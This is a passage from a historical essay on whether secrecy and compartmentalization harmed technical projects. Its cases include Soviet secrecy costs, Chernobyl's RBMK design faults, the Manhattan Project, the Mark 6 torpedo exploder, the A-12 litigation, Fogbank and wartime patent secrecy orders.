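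The figure also excludes the time that people outside the KGB spent complying with secrecy rules. *Counter-Intelligence in a Command Economy* (Harrison and Zaksauskienė, 2013) describes how the Lithuanian KGB supervised science, industry and transport and screened business personnel. A count of files also can't measure the conversations between engineers that secrecy prevented. The secrecy tax shows that Soviet secrecy used a good deal of clerical labour, but not that it made the country's machines worse.

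Harrison gives one example of a machine that the regime's secrecy stopped. In the early 1950s the electrical engineer Vladimir Fridkin designed a Soviet photocopier. His colleagues at the Institute of Crystallography often asked him to copy articles from foreign journals, which let them bypass official channels. When the KGB noticed, it ordered staff to dismantle the machine, and development stopped. The copier itself was not secret, and the authorities were protecting their control over printed matter, so this was a case of censorship as much as secrecy, but the state still lost a useful technology to its own information policy. Imported photocopiers had to be bought with foreign currency, and in 1974 Moscow turned down the Lithuanian KGB's own request for a Xerox because that currency was scarce.

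### Secrecy and state capacity

Harrison's *Secret Leviathan* relates the secrecy tax to state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions. He argues that a little secrecy raises capacity because it "keeps out opportunists and troublemakers", while too much lowers it, even if it makes the ruler safer.

There is good evidence that Soviet secrecy kept figures from officials whose job was to use them. In August 1948 the Finance Ministry was preparing the national budget, which had to cover the upkeep of millions of prisoners and guards in the labour camps. It asked the Interior Ministry to confirm how many there were. The Interior Ministry refused, saying that too many people in the Finance Ministry and the banks would see the numbers, and proposed to supply only financial totals in future. By Brezhnev's time, according to Harrison, the defence budget was so secret that most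 members of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, did not know it. Mikhail Gorbachev later complained that, when he was second in the party, his patron Yuri Andropov had kept the real economic figures from him. The documents do not show which decisions went wrong as a result.

The first half of Harrison's argument, that some secrecy is productive, is weaker. Åslund (2023), an economist who reviewed the book and admired it, objected that Harrison never substantiates this claim. He pointed out that the Nordic countries have practised extreme public transparency since the eighteenth century and have the least corruption and the greatest state capacity in the world. Those countries also keep military secrets, so their example can't show what happens to a state with none, but it does suggest that the productive amount is small.

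The Russian economist Dmitry Fomin (2024) attacked Harrison's book from the opposite side. In *The Myth of Leviathan*, he argued that the danger of war, not the Communist Party's wish to stay in power, explains Soviet secrecy. Harrison traces the system partly to *konspiratsiia*, the habits of concealment that the Bolsheviks learned as an underground party. Fomin replied that secrecy should then have been tightest in the 1920s, when the old conspirators were still in charge, but the government published a great deal of economic data in those years. It began to restrict publication in 1932, after Japan had attacked Manchuria, as military spending rose from 2.3 percent of national output in 1930 to 8.2 percent in 1932. It relaxed the restrictions somewhat from 1957, once the country had nuclear missiles. Britain and Germany also withheld their economic statistics during the Second World War.

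Fomin's chronology is a fair objection to explanations based only on old habits. But the secret departments date from 1922, and the party had written down its need-to-know rule by 1927, both before the military build-up he describes. A threat from Japan or Germany also does little to explain why one Soviet ministry would not tell another how many prisoners it had to feed. Harrison, in a passage Fomin quotes, wrote that the leaders did not distinguish between the survival of the country and the security of the regime. If that is right, the two motives can hardly be separated.

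The dispute bears more on whether secrecy was justified than on how heavy a burden it was. Harrison's figure of a third covers 1954 to 1982, and although Fomin counts most of those years as relatively open, clerks were still filling in their ledgers.

### The bomb and the stolen papers

Fomin credits secrecy with a success in the atomic project. He writes that the test of August 1949 surprised Western analysts, who expected a Soviet bomb only between 1960 and 1965. The test did surprise them, but his dates look too late. A CIA estimate of July 1949 gave mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest possible one. Secrecy therefore helped the Soviet Union by hiding the bomb's progress from its main rival, but the rival's estimate was off by about four years rather than ten or more.

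The project also kept secrets from its own scientists, as the standard history, David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), describes. From early 1943 the government let Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge, read reports that Soviet agents had obtained in Britain and the United States. A few others, including Yulii Khariton, who led the weapon's design, saw such material later, but most of the physicists did not know it existed. Kurchatov gave them problems to solve and could tell from the stolen papers whether their answers were on the right track, but he did not say how he knew.

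The documented effect is that Soviet scientists repeated work Americans had already done. The repetition was useful because Lavrentii Beria, the police chief who ran the project from 1945, suspected that the reports might contain disinformation, and independent calculation was the best way to find out. The first Soviet bomb copied the American plutonium bomb. Scientists who had worked through the physics themselves could then go further, and in 1951 they tested their own design, which was lighter and more powerful.

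The supply of uranium determined much of the timetable for the Soviet bomb, and the country had little at the end of the war. Kurchatov's first reactor started in December 1946, partly on uranium that Soviet teams had found in Germany, and the first reactor to produce plutonium for weapons started in 1948. Holloway thought that the country could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, so the papers obtained by spies may have saved two or three years, although very few people read them.

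The claim that compartments slowed the Soviet bomb is unsupported. Supporting it would require finding a calculation or design choice that delayed the test and that a larger circle of readers would have settled sooner. Faster theoretical work would have gained the project little while it was waiting for plutonium. The project's speed doesn't prove that compartments were harmless, because nobody knows how fast Kurchatov's colleagues would have worked if they had seen the papers. But the Soviet project and the Manhattan Project, which had similar rules, both show that a project can succeed under them.

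### The N1 moon rocket

The N1 was the giant rocket the Soviet Union meant to use to land a cosmonaut on the Moon. It failed on all four of its flights, between February 1969 and November 1972, and lost its government support in 1974. Soviet officials did not publicly admit until 1989 that the programme had existed. Because the Soviet Union hid its moon programme and lost the race, the N1 looks like a good example of secrecy harming those who keep it.

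The historian Asif Siddiqi, in *Challenge to Apollo* (2000), attributes the failure of the Soviet Moon programme mainly to causes other than secrecy. The government approved a landing only in August 1964, three years after President Kennedy had set the American goal, and it divided its money among rival designers. Sergei Korolev, who led the N1, wanted engines that burned kerosene and liquid oxygen. Valentin Glushko, the country's leading engine builder, preferred toxic propellants that could be stored at ordinary temperatures, and he refused to build what Korolev wanted. Korolev turned to Nikolai Kuznetsov, whose bureau was known for aircraft engines. Kuznetsov could supply only fairly small rocket engines, so the N1's first stage needed thirty of them.

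Korolev died in January 1966, and his successors never fired the complete first stage on the ground before launch. A stand big enough would have taken money and time the programme did not have. NASA fired the first stages of its Saturn V moon rocket on the ground before flying them. The Soviet engineers learned in flight how thirty engines, their plumbing and their control system behaved together.

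The people who made these decisions knew the facts that mattered. Korolev and Glushko understood each other's position and argued it out in front of officials, and the managers who did without a test stand knew what they were skipping. But the government hid the project's existence from the public and from foreigners. Public criticism might have forced it to pay for a stand, though close scrutiny of Apollo by the American press and Congress did not prevent the fire that killed three astronauts on the launch pad in January 1967. So the claim that compartments or secrecy wrecked the N1 is also only an assertion, and the feud, the money and the missing tests explain the failures without it.

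Secrecy is a somewhat better explanation for what happened afterwards. Kuznetsov had developed an improved engine that never flew on the N1. The government ordered the hardware scrapped, but he put his engines into storage. In the 1990s the American company Aerojet bought several dozen of them, and its engineers admired a way of burning kerosene and oxygen that American designers had long considered impractical. For about twenty years almost nobody outside the Soviet industry had known that the engines existed, so no foreign customer could ask for them. But as with Flowers and the Post Office, the person best placed to use the work knew about it. Glushko took over Korolev's old bureau in 1974 and did not want to use a rival's engines.

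### The reactor and its two faults

The record is much more useful for the RBMK, the type of Soviet power reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, in Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a revised account by the safety advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), reprints two Soviet investigations and describes two faults in the reactor's design.

One fault was that steam sped up the chain reaction. The water that cooled the fuel also absorbed some of the neutrons that kept the reaction going. When the water boiled into steam, it absorbed fewer, so the reaction made more heat and boiled more water. Reactivity measures how far a chain reaction is from holding steady, and physicists often express it in units of β, the small fraction of neutrons that fission releases after a delay. Once reactivity exceeds β, the reaction can grow without those delayed neutrons,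 and power can multiply within a fraction of a second. In an RBMK with fuel of the usual age, losing all the cooling water would have added four to five β of reactivity. The effect was stronger when fewer control rods were in the core.

The other fault was in the control rods, which absorb neutrons and so slow or stop the reaction. A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of most rods. When operators pulled a rod all the way up, its graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. When the rod came down, the graphite first pushed that water out. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, so an emergency shutdown could begin by speeding up the reaction at the bottom of the core. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

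### Who knew, and when

People in the Soviet nuclear industry knew about both faults before 1986. The 1991 report of a commission led by N. A. Shteynberg, which the IAEA reprinted, found that engineers had been measuring the steam effect since the first RBMK started up at Leningrad in 1973. They also measured it at Chernobyl's own Units 1 and 2, where it rose to about five β as the fuel aged and the plant removed the extra absorbers supplied with the first load. The plant therefore had the measurements, but its operators had no explanation of how the effect could destroy a reactor.

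An accident in 1975 at Leningrad Unit 1, where a local surge in the reaction damaged the reactor, could have supplied one. The IAEA group concluded that Chernobyl's operating staff were "not aware of the nature and causes" of this accident. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the industry responded by adding limits on the reactivity margin, which counts how many rods' worth of control remains in the core. Below 26 rods, the chief engineer had to approve further operation, and below 15 the operators had to shut the reactor down. The staff at Chernobyl and other plants understood these limits as a way to keep power evenly spread across a very large core. They did not know that the limits were also needed because pulling out more rods strengthened the steam effect.

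The rule was also hard to follow. A computer about 50 metres from the control console needed 10 to 15 minutes to calculate the margin, and the automatic protection system did not take the margin into account.

Physicists discovered the control rod fault at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. This time the chief design organization did write to the other organizations and to all plants with RBMK reactors, saying that it intended to restrict how far operators could withdraw the rods. It never imposed the restrictions. The chief design engineer also promised design changes but did not make them, and the plants did not add the precautions he recommended to their operating instructions. Many people apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise. The IAEA group wrote that "apparently the matter was forgotten".

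In December 1984 a council of experts from several ministries approved measures to bring the existing RBMK reactors partly into line with safety regulations. Its expert commissions did not address some of the reactor characteristics that later mattered at Chernobyl.

On 25 April 1986 the staff of Chernobyl Unit 4 prepared to test whether a slowing turbine could still power the cooling pumps. The reactor ran at half power for about 11 hours, then its output fell almost to nothing, for reasons the investigators could not establish. Xenon, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons, built up in the core, and the operators pulled out nearly all the control rods to raise the power again. They reached 200 megawatts of heat instead of the planned 700, changed the plan on the spot and began the test. The pumps slowed, more water turned to steam, and the reaction grew. When the rods were then inserted,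 they first increased reactivity at the bottom of the core. The IAEA group thought this was probably a decisive contribution to the explosion, though it did not claim to be certain what had started the surge.

### What secrecy had to do with it

Classification is the common explanation for all of this, but it is unproven. *The Soviet Union's pre-Chernobyl nuclear safety record*, a blog post, states that officials treated reactor accidents as state secrets and denied information about them even to the industry's own managers and operators. This is plausible as a description of Soviet habits, given what Harrison found in other ministries. But the IAEA group's report attributes the ignorance about Leningrad to poor communication between the organizations that ran the plants, and never mentions classification. Proof would require the order that restricted the Leningrad findings or evidence that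 someone refused to share them.

The Ignalina discovery is evidence against that version, since the designers sent their warning to every plant concerned. The lessons of the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in the United States were also available to anyone, but the IAEA's director general wrote that the Soviet Union had not acted on them. An industry that ignored both the warning and these lessons might well have ignored a full report on Leningrad.

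There were other causes too. The officials who chose a reactor for Chernobyl picked the RBMK, the worst of three designs on engineering and economic grounds, because its equipment was easier to get. According to IChemE, the British chemical engineers' institution, only one factory had the expertise to make the pressure vessels for the preferred design. The RBMK's designers accepted a strong steam effect because they wanted to burn the fuel for longer. Until 1984 the body that supervised nuclear safety was a division of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design. In 1975 the supervisors approved the safety report for Units 3 and 4, which did not list the ways the reactor broke Soviet regulations.

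The operators' conduct also mattered. The IAEA group withdrew several of its earlier accusations against them but still found that they had broken rules and had been wrong to change the test. Dyatlov (1995), in *Why INSAG has still got it wrong*, rejected even the revised account. He had been the plant's deputy chief engineer and had gone to prison for the accident, so he had an obvious interest in blaming the design.

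An operator who thinks that a limit concerns the even spread of power may let it slip for an hour to finish a test. Knowing that the emergency button can raise the power below that limit would give the operator a much stronger reason to stop. This is an inference from what the staff did and did not know, but it makes the RBMK the best of the three Soviet cases for showing the harm that withheld knowledge can do. It remains unproven that the knowledge was withheld because of a secrecy rule.

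### Hiding the fault from the world

The evidence of deliberate concealment is stronger for the months after the accident. According to Shteynberg's commission, reports to the Soviet government's inquiry had identified some of the design defects by the end of May or early June 1986. In August, Soviet scientists in Vienna told experts from other countries that an extremely improbable series of violations by the operators had caused the accident, and they left out the rod fault. The IAEA group found this explanation plausible and repeated it in its first report.

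Foreign analysts found the omission by calculation. The Soviet delegation had handed over data on the rod positions, the power level and the power distribution just before the explosion. When some analysts put these numbers into their own models, they could not make the power rise as fast as the Soviet account required. They looked for something else that could have added reactivity and suggested that the rods had done so. Soviet experts first acknowledged the effect at another conference in Vienna in the autumn of 1987, about a year after they had released the data.

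This small example clearly shows what outside scrutiny can do with partial access, although physicists at Ignalina had already discovered the fault. The IAEA group claimed that an independent review of the reactor before 1986 would "surely" have brought the design defects to light. The history suggests a slightly different benefit, because the Soviet industry had found the defects on its own but lacked a reviewer outside the chain of command who could insist on an answer.

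The remedies were conventional and quick. Soviet officials told the IAEA group that after the accident they replaced the rods with a design that left no water beneath the graphite, cut the time for full insertion from 18 seconds to 12, and added up to 90 fixed absorbers to each core, which weakened the steam effect. They also raised the margin to between 43 and 48 rods and displayed it in the control room. The group noted that some of these changes "had earlier been seen as necessary".

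## American secret projects: what compartments hid from the people who needed to know

The operators at Chernobyl did not know why their operating limits mattered, although engineers in the same industry did. American officials sometimes kept their own people similarly ignorant, and the evidence of the consequences is more varied. It includes participants' memoirs, a frank Navy history of its own failures, contractors' lawsuits against the government, and auditors' reports to Congress. These sources differ considerably on how much of the trouble came from secrecy.

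### Groves and his rule

General Groves ran the Manhattan Project from 17 September 1942 to the end of 1946. In his memoir *Now It Can Be Told*, excerpted in Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his* (2025), he wrote that each member understood "his part in our total effort", and nothing more. He defended the rule partly as protection against spies, who could pass on only what their own job had taught them. He also thought it sped up the work because it kept scientists on their tasks rather than letting them follow their curiosity. If Groves was right about speed, the compartments did the project little or no harm.

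Manhattan Project workers wore badges whose color showed how much they were allowed to know. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Security and Secrecy*, construction workers and junior engineers generally wore red or blue badges, while leading scientists wore white ones, which at Los Alamos admitted them to Oppenheimer's lectures on the project's progress and problems. A physicist at Los Alamos could therefore learn a great deal about the bomb, but most people at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that produced its uranium, did not know what the uranium was for.

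Groves also withheld information from his superiors. For a long time his engineers could not make the barrier, a porous sheet through which one of the Oak Ridge plants was to pump uranium gas. In Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Leslie Groves's Interview (Part 4)*, he recalled seeing no reason to tell a superior, since he could only have reported that things were going badly. He thought this had worked out very well, but admitted that it would have been terrible if he had failed and that nobody in that superior's position should have let him go "freewheeling".

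### Uranium in water

The physicist Richard Feynman told the best-known story against compartmentalization in *Los Alamos From Below*, a talk he gave some thirty years after working there. Oak Ridge was separating uranium-235, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction, from the much more common uranium-238. Its staff could not correctly measure how much uranium-235 their samples contained, and written instructions from Los Alamos had not helped. The physicist Emilio Segrè asked to go and look, but the Army refused at first because its policy was to keep all information about Los Alamos in one place.

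Segrè insisted, and on his tour he saw workers wheeling a large bottle of uranium nitrate dissolved in water. He asked whether they would handle the purified uranium the same way. When they said yes, he asked whether it wouldn't explode. Feynman recalled that the Army first complained that the visit had upset people.

A chain reaction keeps going only if enough uranium-235 is close together for the neutrons from each fission to cause at least one more before they escape. Water reduces the amount needed because its hydrogen slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons are far more likely than fast ones to split uranium-235. A bare sphere of the metal has to weigh about 50 kilograms, but less than one kilogram can be enough when dissolved in water. According to Feynman, the Army knew roughly how much a bomb needed and that the plant would never hold that much purified uranium. The officers did not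 know about the effect of water, so they concluded that there was no danger.

Oppenheimer told Segrè to note every place in the Oak Ridge plant where uranium would collect. At Los Alamos, one group calculated how much uranium could safely be kept in solution, and Feynman's group did the same for boxes of dry powder. Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge, where he found boxes stacked on both sides of the same wall, a hazard Segrè had missed. A colonel wanted him to give the engineers safety rules without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that nobody could follow the rules without understanding them. He also said that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant unless the engineers were told the physics, a warning Oppenheimer had told him to use if necessary. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. The engineers set up small groups to do the calculations themselves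 and began redesigning the plant.

Feynman was a practised storyteller, and his account flatters him. He exaggerated when he said the plant would have blown up, because a chain reaction in a tank of solution usually gives off a burst of heat and deadly radiation without a nuclear explosion. He was more accurate about the effect of water. He first said it cut the amount of uranium needed for a chain reaction to a tenth, then corrected himself to a hundredth, and the true figure lies between the two. The hazard was also real. In June 1958 a solution of enriched uranium at Oak Ridge drained into a drum and started a chain reaction that irradiated eight workers. The plant had by then known about the danger for more than a decade.

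### Nine problems in three months

Another of Feynman's stories contradicts Groves's claim that people work faster when they know only their own task. A group at Los Alamos used IBM punched-card machines to calculate how much energy a bomb would release. The Army had picked young soldiers with engineering ability for the job, housed them in barracks and told them nothing. They punched numbers they did not understand and finished three problems in nine months.

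When Feynman took over the group, Oppenheimer got special permission from the security officers for Feynman to tell the soldiers what the numbers meant. Feynman described a "complete transformation". The soldiers invented better methods and worked at night without supervision. Their output rose from one problem every three months to nine.

The group got an attentive manager at the same time as the explanation. Stanley Frankel, who had designed the system, had stopped supervising it because he was absorbed in making one machine print tables of arctangents. The group also began running two or three problems at once, on cards of different colours. If that alone tripled the output, everything else together accounted for another factor of three. But the explanation may have helped the soldiers find such improvements, and we can't separate their effects using Feynman's account.

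Better evidence comes from the weeks before the first test of the bomb in July 1945, when the group had about a month to calculate the yield of the actual design. While Feynman was away for three days after his wife's death, the soldiers invented a way to correct mistakes without stopping. They had noticed that a wrong number on one card affected only its neighbours in the next cycle, so they ran a small deck of about ten cards around the error while the full deck kept moving, then put the corrected cards back. They would have found this much harder to work out if they had known only which holes to punch.

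### Szilard's eighteen months

The physicist Leo Szilard made the largest claim about how much compartments had harmed the project. He had been among the first to see that a bomb might be possible, and he worked on the project at Columbia University and then in Chicago. *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (Szilard, 1944) contains his notes for a talk with Vannevar Bush, who had directed uranium research before the Army took over. According to the notes, from the autumn of 1940, two years before Groves arrived, officials had forbidden groups working on related problems to exchange views freely.

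Szilard and Enrico Fermi were then studying fission at Columbia, where Harold Urey was studying ways to separate isotopes. Szilard wrote that his group had made the necessary measurements but had not realized that separated uranium-235 could make a lightweight bomb. British physicists, who could discuss both subjects with each other, did realize this, and their government told the Americans in mid-1941.

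In December 1945, Szilard told a Senate committee that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb by eighteen months, Leviero reported in the New York Times article *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*. Szilard's "best guess" was that the United States could have had a bomb by about the spring of 1944, before the invasion of Europe.

Szilard's dates account for only part of the delay. If American scientists had understood in the autumn of 1940 what they learned in the middle of 1941, they would have gained perhaps nine months. His notes describe many other delays, some caused by secrecy and some by ordinary bad management. He complained that the work had too little money until the end of 1941, that the Army lost four months by choosing an unsuitable engineering firm, and that moving an experimental reactor from Chicago to Tennessee delayed the work by five more. He blamed a general habit of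 giving authority to people who knew only what they were told.

A different episode from 1941 supports Szilard better than his arithmetic does. Lyman Briggs, the chairman of the American uranium committee, locked the British findings in his safe. The British physicist Mark Oliphant discovered on a visit that summer that the other members had not seen them. But Szilard's picture of British freedom was too generous. Britain at first kept the refugees Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls off its own uranium committee because they were enemy aliens, even though their calculation had started its programme.

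Szilard also described a less obvious harm, from what the Chicago scientists called the question-and-answer game. The chemical company du Pont, which was building reactors in Washington State to make plutonium, sent Chicago its questions one at a time. If it asked what distance between reactors would be safe, the scientists would make the most pessimistic assumptions they could think of and answer ten miles. Answering such narrow questions could make the plant wasteful, and Szilard thought the scientists would have given a very different answer if somebody had shown them the whole plan and asked them to balance safety against labour, materials and time.

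He argued that nobody could predict who would think of a better method, so the project should give the basic facts to many people. When Feynman's Princeton group sent him to Chicago to learn about the bomb, he asked each team to explain a problem to him. One of his casual suggestions solved in half an hour a problem that a team had worked on for three months.

Szilard's judgement was not always good, though. In February 1944 he gave the plutonium reactors hardly more than an even chance of running for a reasonable time, and he was no more hopeful about the plant that depended on Groves's barrier, but both worked. He also thought du Pont's caution very wasteful. The first large reactor stalled soon after it started in September 1944 because xenon was absorbing its neutrons, and du Pont could overcome the problem only because that caution had led its engineers to add about five hundred more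 fuel channels than the physicists had asked for.

Szilard and Groves were also unreliable sources on each other. According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, security officials recommended in June 1943 that the Army stop watching Szilard, and Groves refused, although the surveillance had found nothing. Szilard himself favored some secrecy. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth credited him and a small group of other foreign-born physicists with much of the early effort to restrict publication on fission. Szilard wanted to keep the subject from Germany while letting American scientists discuss it among themselves.

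### A torpedo exploder the fleet had never heard of

The Navy's trouble with its Mark 6 (or Mark VI) torpedo exploder is better documented. The Navy admits most of it in *Torpedoes*, a chapter of its history of the Bureau of Ordnance, its weapons office. An ordinary exploder detonated a torpedo when it hit the side of a ship, where warships were increasingly well protected. The Mark 6 could also detect how a steel hull distorted the earth's magnetic field, so a torpedo could explode underneath the ship and break its keel.

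The Navy's torpedo station at Newport, Rhode Island, began work on the magnetic exploder in 1922 and tried it on an old submarine in May 1926. According to the Bureau's history, the first shot sank the target. A U.S. Naval Institute article says the first of two shots passed under the hull without exploding. The Submarine Review's *A New Perspective* also reports two shots and describes an official photograph of each. The Navy did not fire another live torpedo with a magnetic exploder at a target before the war, apparently because the targets and torpedoes cost too much.

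One success in two shots gives almost no information about reliability. If p is the chance that a single shot works, the chance of exactly one success in two is 2 × p × (1 − p). That is 18 percent whether the device works nine times in ten or one time in ten.

The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance did not tell the fleet that its magnetic torpedo exploder existed. It issued the Mark 5, a copy without the magnetic feature, for crews to use until they needed the real one. Even the workers at Newport had only a vague idea of what they were making, and a small group did all the assembly and testing in seclusion. Meanwhile, Britain, Germany and Italy developed their own magnetic exploders, so the Bureau was keeping its own submarine officers from learning about an idea that those navies already had.

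In 1939 the exploders were going off too early in tests, and Newport could not explain why. The Bureau sent a physicist, who found four causes in about a week and reported that the engineers were not testing the device properly. The corrections the Bureau ordered were inadequate. In the summer of 1941 its new chief, Admiral William Blandy, decided that familiarizing the fleet with the weapon mattered more than keeping it secret. He began training selected officers and issued a limited number of exploders, but the fleet did not have time to test them before the Japanese attacked Pearl Harbor that December.

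In combat the Navy found the faults one at a time, because each hid the next. The Mark 14, the submarines' main torpedo, ran about ten feet too deep. The Bureau admitted this in August 1942, after officers in the fleet had fired some through nets. Once captains corrected for depth, they saw more torpedoes explode before reaching the target. The earth's magnetic field varies with latitude, and the Navy had done most of its testing at a single magnetic latitude. Submariners estimated that about 10 percent of their shots exploded early, while the Bureau put the figure at no more than 2 percent.

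Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, ordered the magnetic feature switched off in the summer of 1943. The Bureau's history dates the order to 24 July, but the two naval journals give 24 June. Crews then saw how often torpedoes hit a ship and failed to explode. On 24 July the submarine *Tinosa* fired fifteen at a Japanese tanker and claimed twelve hits, but only the first two salvos exploded. The captain took his last torpedo back for inspection. Staff at Pearl Harbor fired torpedoes at a cliff and dropped warheads onto steel plates, found that a square hit jammed the firing pin, and fitted a lighter part. According to the Naval Institute, the exploder became reliable in October 1943, about twenty-two months after the United States entered the war. Submarines in the South West Pacific kept using the magnetic feature until the spring of 1944.

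Secrecy did not cause the torpedoes' depth fault, which Newport missed because its measuring instrument had the same error as the mechanism it was checking. In 1938 a destroyer command off California found that its practice torpedoes came up covered in mud from water 90 feet deep, and the Bureau's inspector mostly blamed poor maintenance. An office that dismissed this evidence might also have dismissed complaints about the exploder.

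But secrecy did deprive the Navy of many free tests. To avoid damaging their torpedoes, crews on exercises set them to run beneath the target, which was just how the magnetic feature was supposed to work. The Bureau's history makes this point, and says that measures meant to protect the device "hid its defects from those who made the regulations". Practice would not have revealed the jammed pin, since crews avoided hitting anything. Newport could have found it without telling anyone, by dropping warheads onto steel plates as Pearl Harbor later did.

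According to the Bureau's history, the exploder's extreme complexity was almost as much to blame as secrecy and unrealistic tests. Germany's navy had similar failures, which a Naval Submarine League article attributes to inadequate testing before the war. The Navy could test a secret weapon thoroughly, as it did with the proximity fuze, which used radio to explode an anti-aircraft shell near its target and remained secret throughout the war. According to The Submarine Review, the Bureau required a 50 percent success rate before production, the developers shot down three drones in the decisive trial, and production testing took place at fourteen proving grounds.

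### The A-12 and the evidence nobody could see

Secrecy may have caused the A-12 programme to fail, and it prevented anyone from proving that it did. In January 1988 the Navy hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to develop the A-12, a carrier-based stealth attack aircraft, at a fixed price of about $4.8 billion. Lockheed and Northrop had already developed stealth aircraft for the Air Force, in programmes that only some people with security clearances were allowed to know about. Northrop was part of a rival team for the A-12, but that team declined to make a final offer at a fixed price.

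The A-12 grew much heavier than planned, partly because its large composite parts were difficult to design and build. In mid-1990 the contractors told the Navy that they would miss the schedule and exceed the contract price by more than they could absorb. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney cancelled the aircraft in January 1991. The Navy declared the companies in default and demanded back about $1.35 billion it had paid them.

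The companies sued, claiming that the government knew from other secret programmes how to design and manufacture stealth aircraft and had failed to share that knowledge with them. American law can excuse a contractor's failure if the government withheld vital knowledge that the contractor could not reasonably have got elsewhere. To prove this, the companies would have had to show a court what the government knew about stealth. The trial court allowed a limited exchange of evidence, but military secrets got out, and the Air Force warned that going further would endanger more. The court then ended the inquiry.

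The case reached the Supreme Court as *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011). The government had used the state-secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence from a court when disclosure would harm national security. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for a unanimous court that the government could not pursue its claim of default while the privilege blocked a plausible defence to it. The court left both sides where they had been when the suit began, so the companies kept the $1.35 billion but did not get the further $1.2 billion or so that they wanted. The justices did not decide whether the government had withheld anything useful, because they could not see the evidence. The parties settled in 2014, when the companies agreed to provide aircraft and services worth $400 million.

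The A-12's contractors faced a bill for more than a billion dollars, so they had an obvious reason to blame the government's secrecy, and the Navy had its own evidence of bad management. Its 1990 inquiry, led by the lawyer Chester Paul Beach, found that managers had accepted optimistic forecasts while the programme's cost reports showed serious trouble. In April 1990, weeks before the contractors announced the overrun, Cheney had assured Congress that the A-12 was on course. Groves had taken the same risk when he said nothing about the barrier, but his engineers solved the problem in time.

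### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead for American submarine missiles. The government made it at Oak Ridge in the 1980s and later closed the plant. When the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, decided to refurbish the W76, it needed more Fogbank. In March 2009 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported that the agency had kept few records of the manufacturing process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Relearning the process contributed to a delay of about a year and cost about $69 million.

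Los Alamos described the technical problem in its own journal the same year. When engineers rebuilt the old process, the new Fogbank was not good enough. They eventually found that the original raw material had contained an impurity the finished product needed, and that modern cleaning was removing it. Fuller records and more interviews with retired workers would have helped, but they could not have revealed the impurity's role, because the people who made Fogbank in the 1980s had not known that it mattered.

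Secrecy may have contributed to the loss of knowledge about how to make Fogbank. The government does not say publicly what the material is, so universities could not study it, no commercial company made it, and the knowledge depended on one small workforce. But this is an inference, and the auditors blamed the records and the departures. Industries can also lose knowledge this way when nothing is classified. During the Second World War, a new factory in Illinois struggled to make torpedoes for destroyers because much of the method existed only in the memories of Newport's craftsmen or in "some foreman's little black book", as the Bureau's history puts it. Groves's reluctance to put anything on paper shows how secrecy can lead to poor records, but there is no evidence that it had this effect at Oak Ridge in the 1980s.

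### The reply that the bomb worked

Defenders of compartments can point to the success of the Manhattan Project. *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995) notes that its scientists designed and built the weapons essentially from scratch in less than three years. This is strong evidence against the claim that compartments make difficult technical work impossible. It is weaker evidence that they did no harm, because the project had the money to pursue several ways of making bomb material at once, so trouble with one method did not stop the others, whereas the Navy had no second exploder programme to fall back on.

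The project also made exceptions to compartmentalization when the rule threatened to do serious damage. Groves put up with the colloquium, the Army let Segrè go to Oak Ridge, a colonel changed his mind in five minutes, and the security officers let Feynman give his lecture. Because a determined scientist could sometimes get compartments opened, the bomb's success is weak evidence of how the project would have gone if everyone had followed the rule strictly.

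Fuchs and Hall, the two scientists who passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union, both worked at Los Alamos, where people talked most freely. Groves could have cited them as evidence that the exceptions harmed security, but both had jobs on the plutonium bomb itself, so even a strict need-to-know rule would have given them much of what they passed on.

In the Manhattan Project and the Navy, someone on the American side already had the missing knowledge or could have found it. Los Alamos understood slow neutrons, Urey's group and Szilard's each had part of the case for a small bomb, and submarine crews were already firing torpedoes under ships. If the A-12's contractors were right, the Air Force's stealth programmes had the knowledge they needed. Fogbank is the exception, because nobody had known about the impurity. None of the remedies required telling the enemy anything. Segrè and Feynman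 already had clearances, and the Bureau of Ordnance could have begun training the Navy's officers years before 1941.

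## Inventions kept secret by order: wartime patents and public-key cryptography

Most of the American projects had problems besides secrecy, and nobody could rerun them without it, so its effect is hard to isolate. Patents allow a better test. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office kept thousands of inventions secret, then released nearly all of them on one day. Many similar inventions were public throughout, so economists can compare how often other inventors built on each group.

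### How a secrecy order worked

A patent gives an inventor a temporary right to stop others from using an invention in exchange for describing it publicly. In July 1940 Congress allowed the Patent Office to issue secrecy orders, which withheld a patent and forbade the inventor to disclose the invention for as long as publication might be "detrimental to the public safety or defense".

Gross reconstructed the procedure from government archives. When a patent examiner thought an application was relevant to national defence, he sent it to a special office, where technical staff from up to four agencies reviewed it. A secrecy order needed only one agency's recommendation, but all four had to agree to lift it. The inventor received a standard letter that offered no means of appeal. If he disclosed the invention, he could lose the patent, be fined $10,000 and spend two years in prison. He could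 offer the invention to the government, which might pay him for using it if a patent was eventually granted.

A firm could face conflicting rules from two governments. National Cash Register risked losing its British patent rights unless it pursued an application in Britain, which the American secrecy order forbade.

Officials issued about 11,200 secrecy orders, roughly one for every 25 patents filed. Among applications from 1939 to 1945 that eventually became patents, orders covered 45 percent of those in cryptography, 38 percent in radar and 29 percent in synthetic resins and rubber. On 30 August 1945 the new patent commissioner, Casper Ooms, met the agencies and gave them 90 days to list the inventions they wanted to keep secret. Orders on all other inventions lapsed on 30 November. By the end of the year fewer than 800 orders remained in force, mostly on nuclear energy.

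### Why one release date helps

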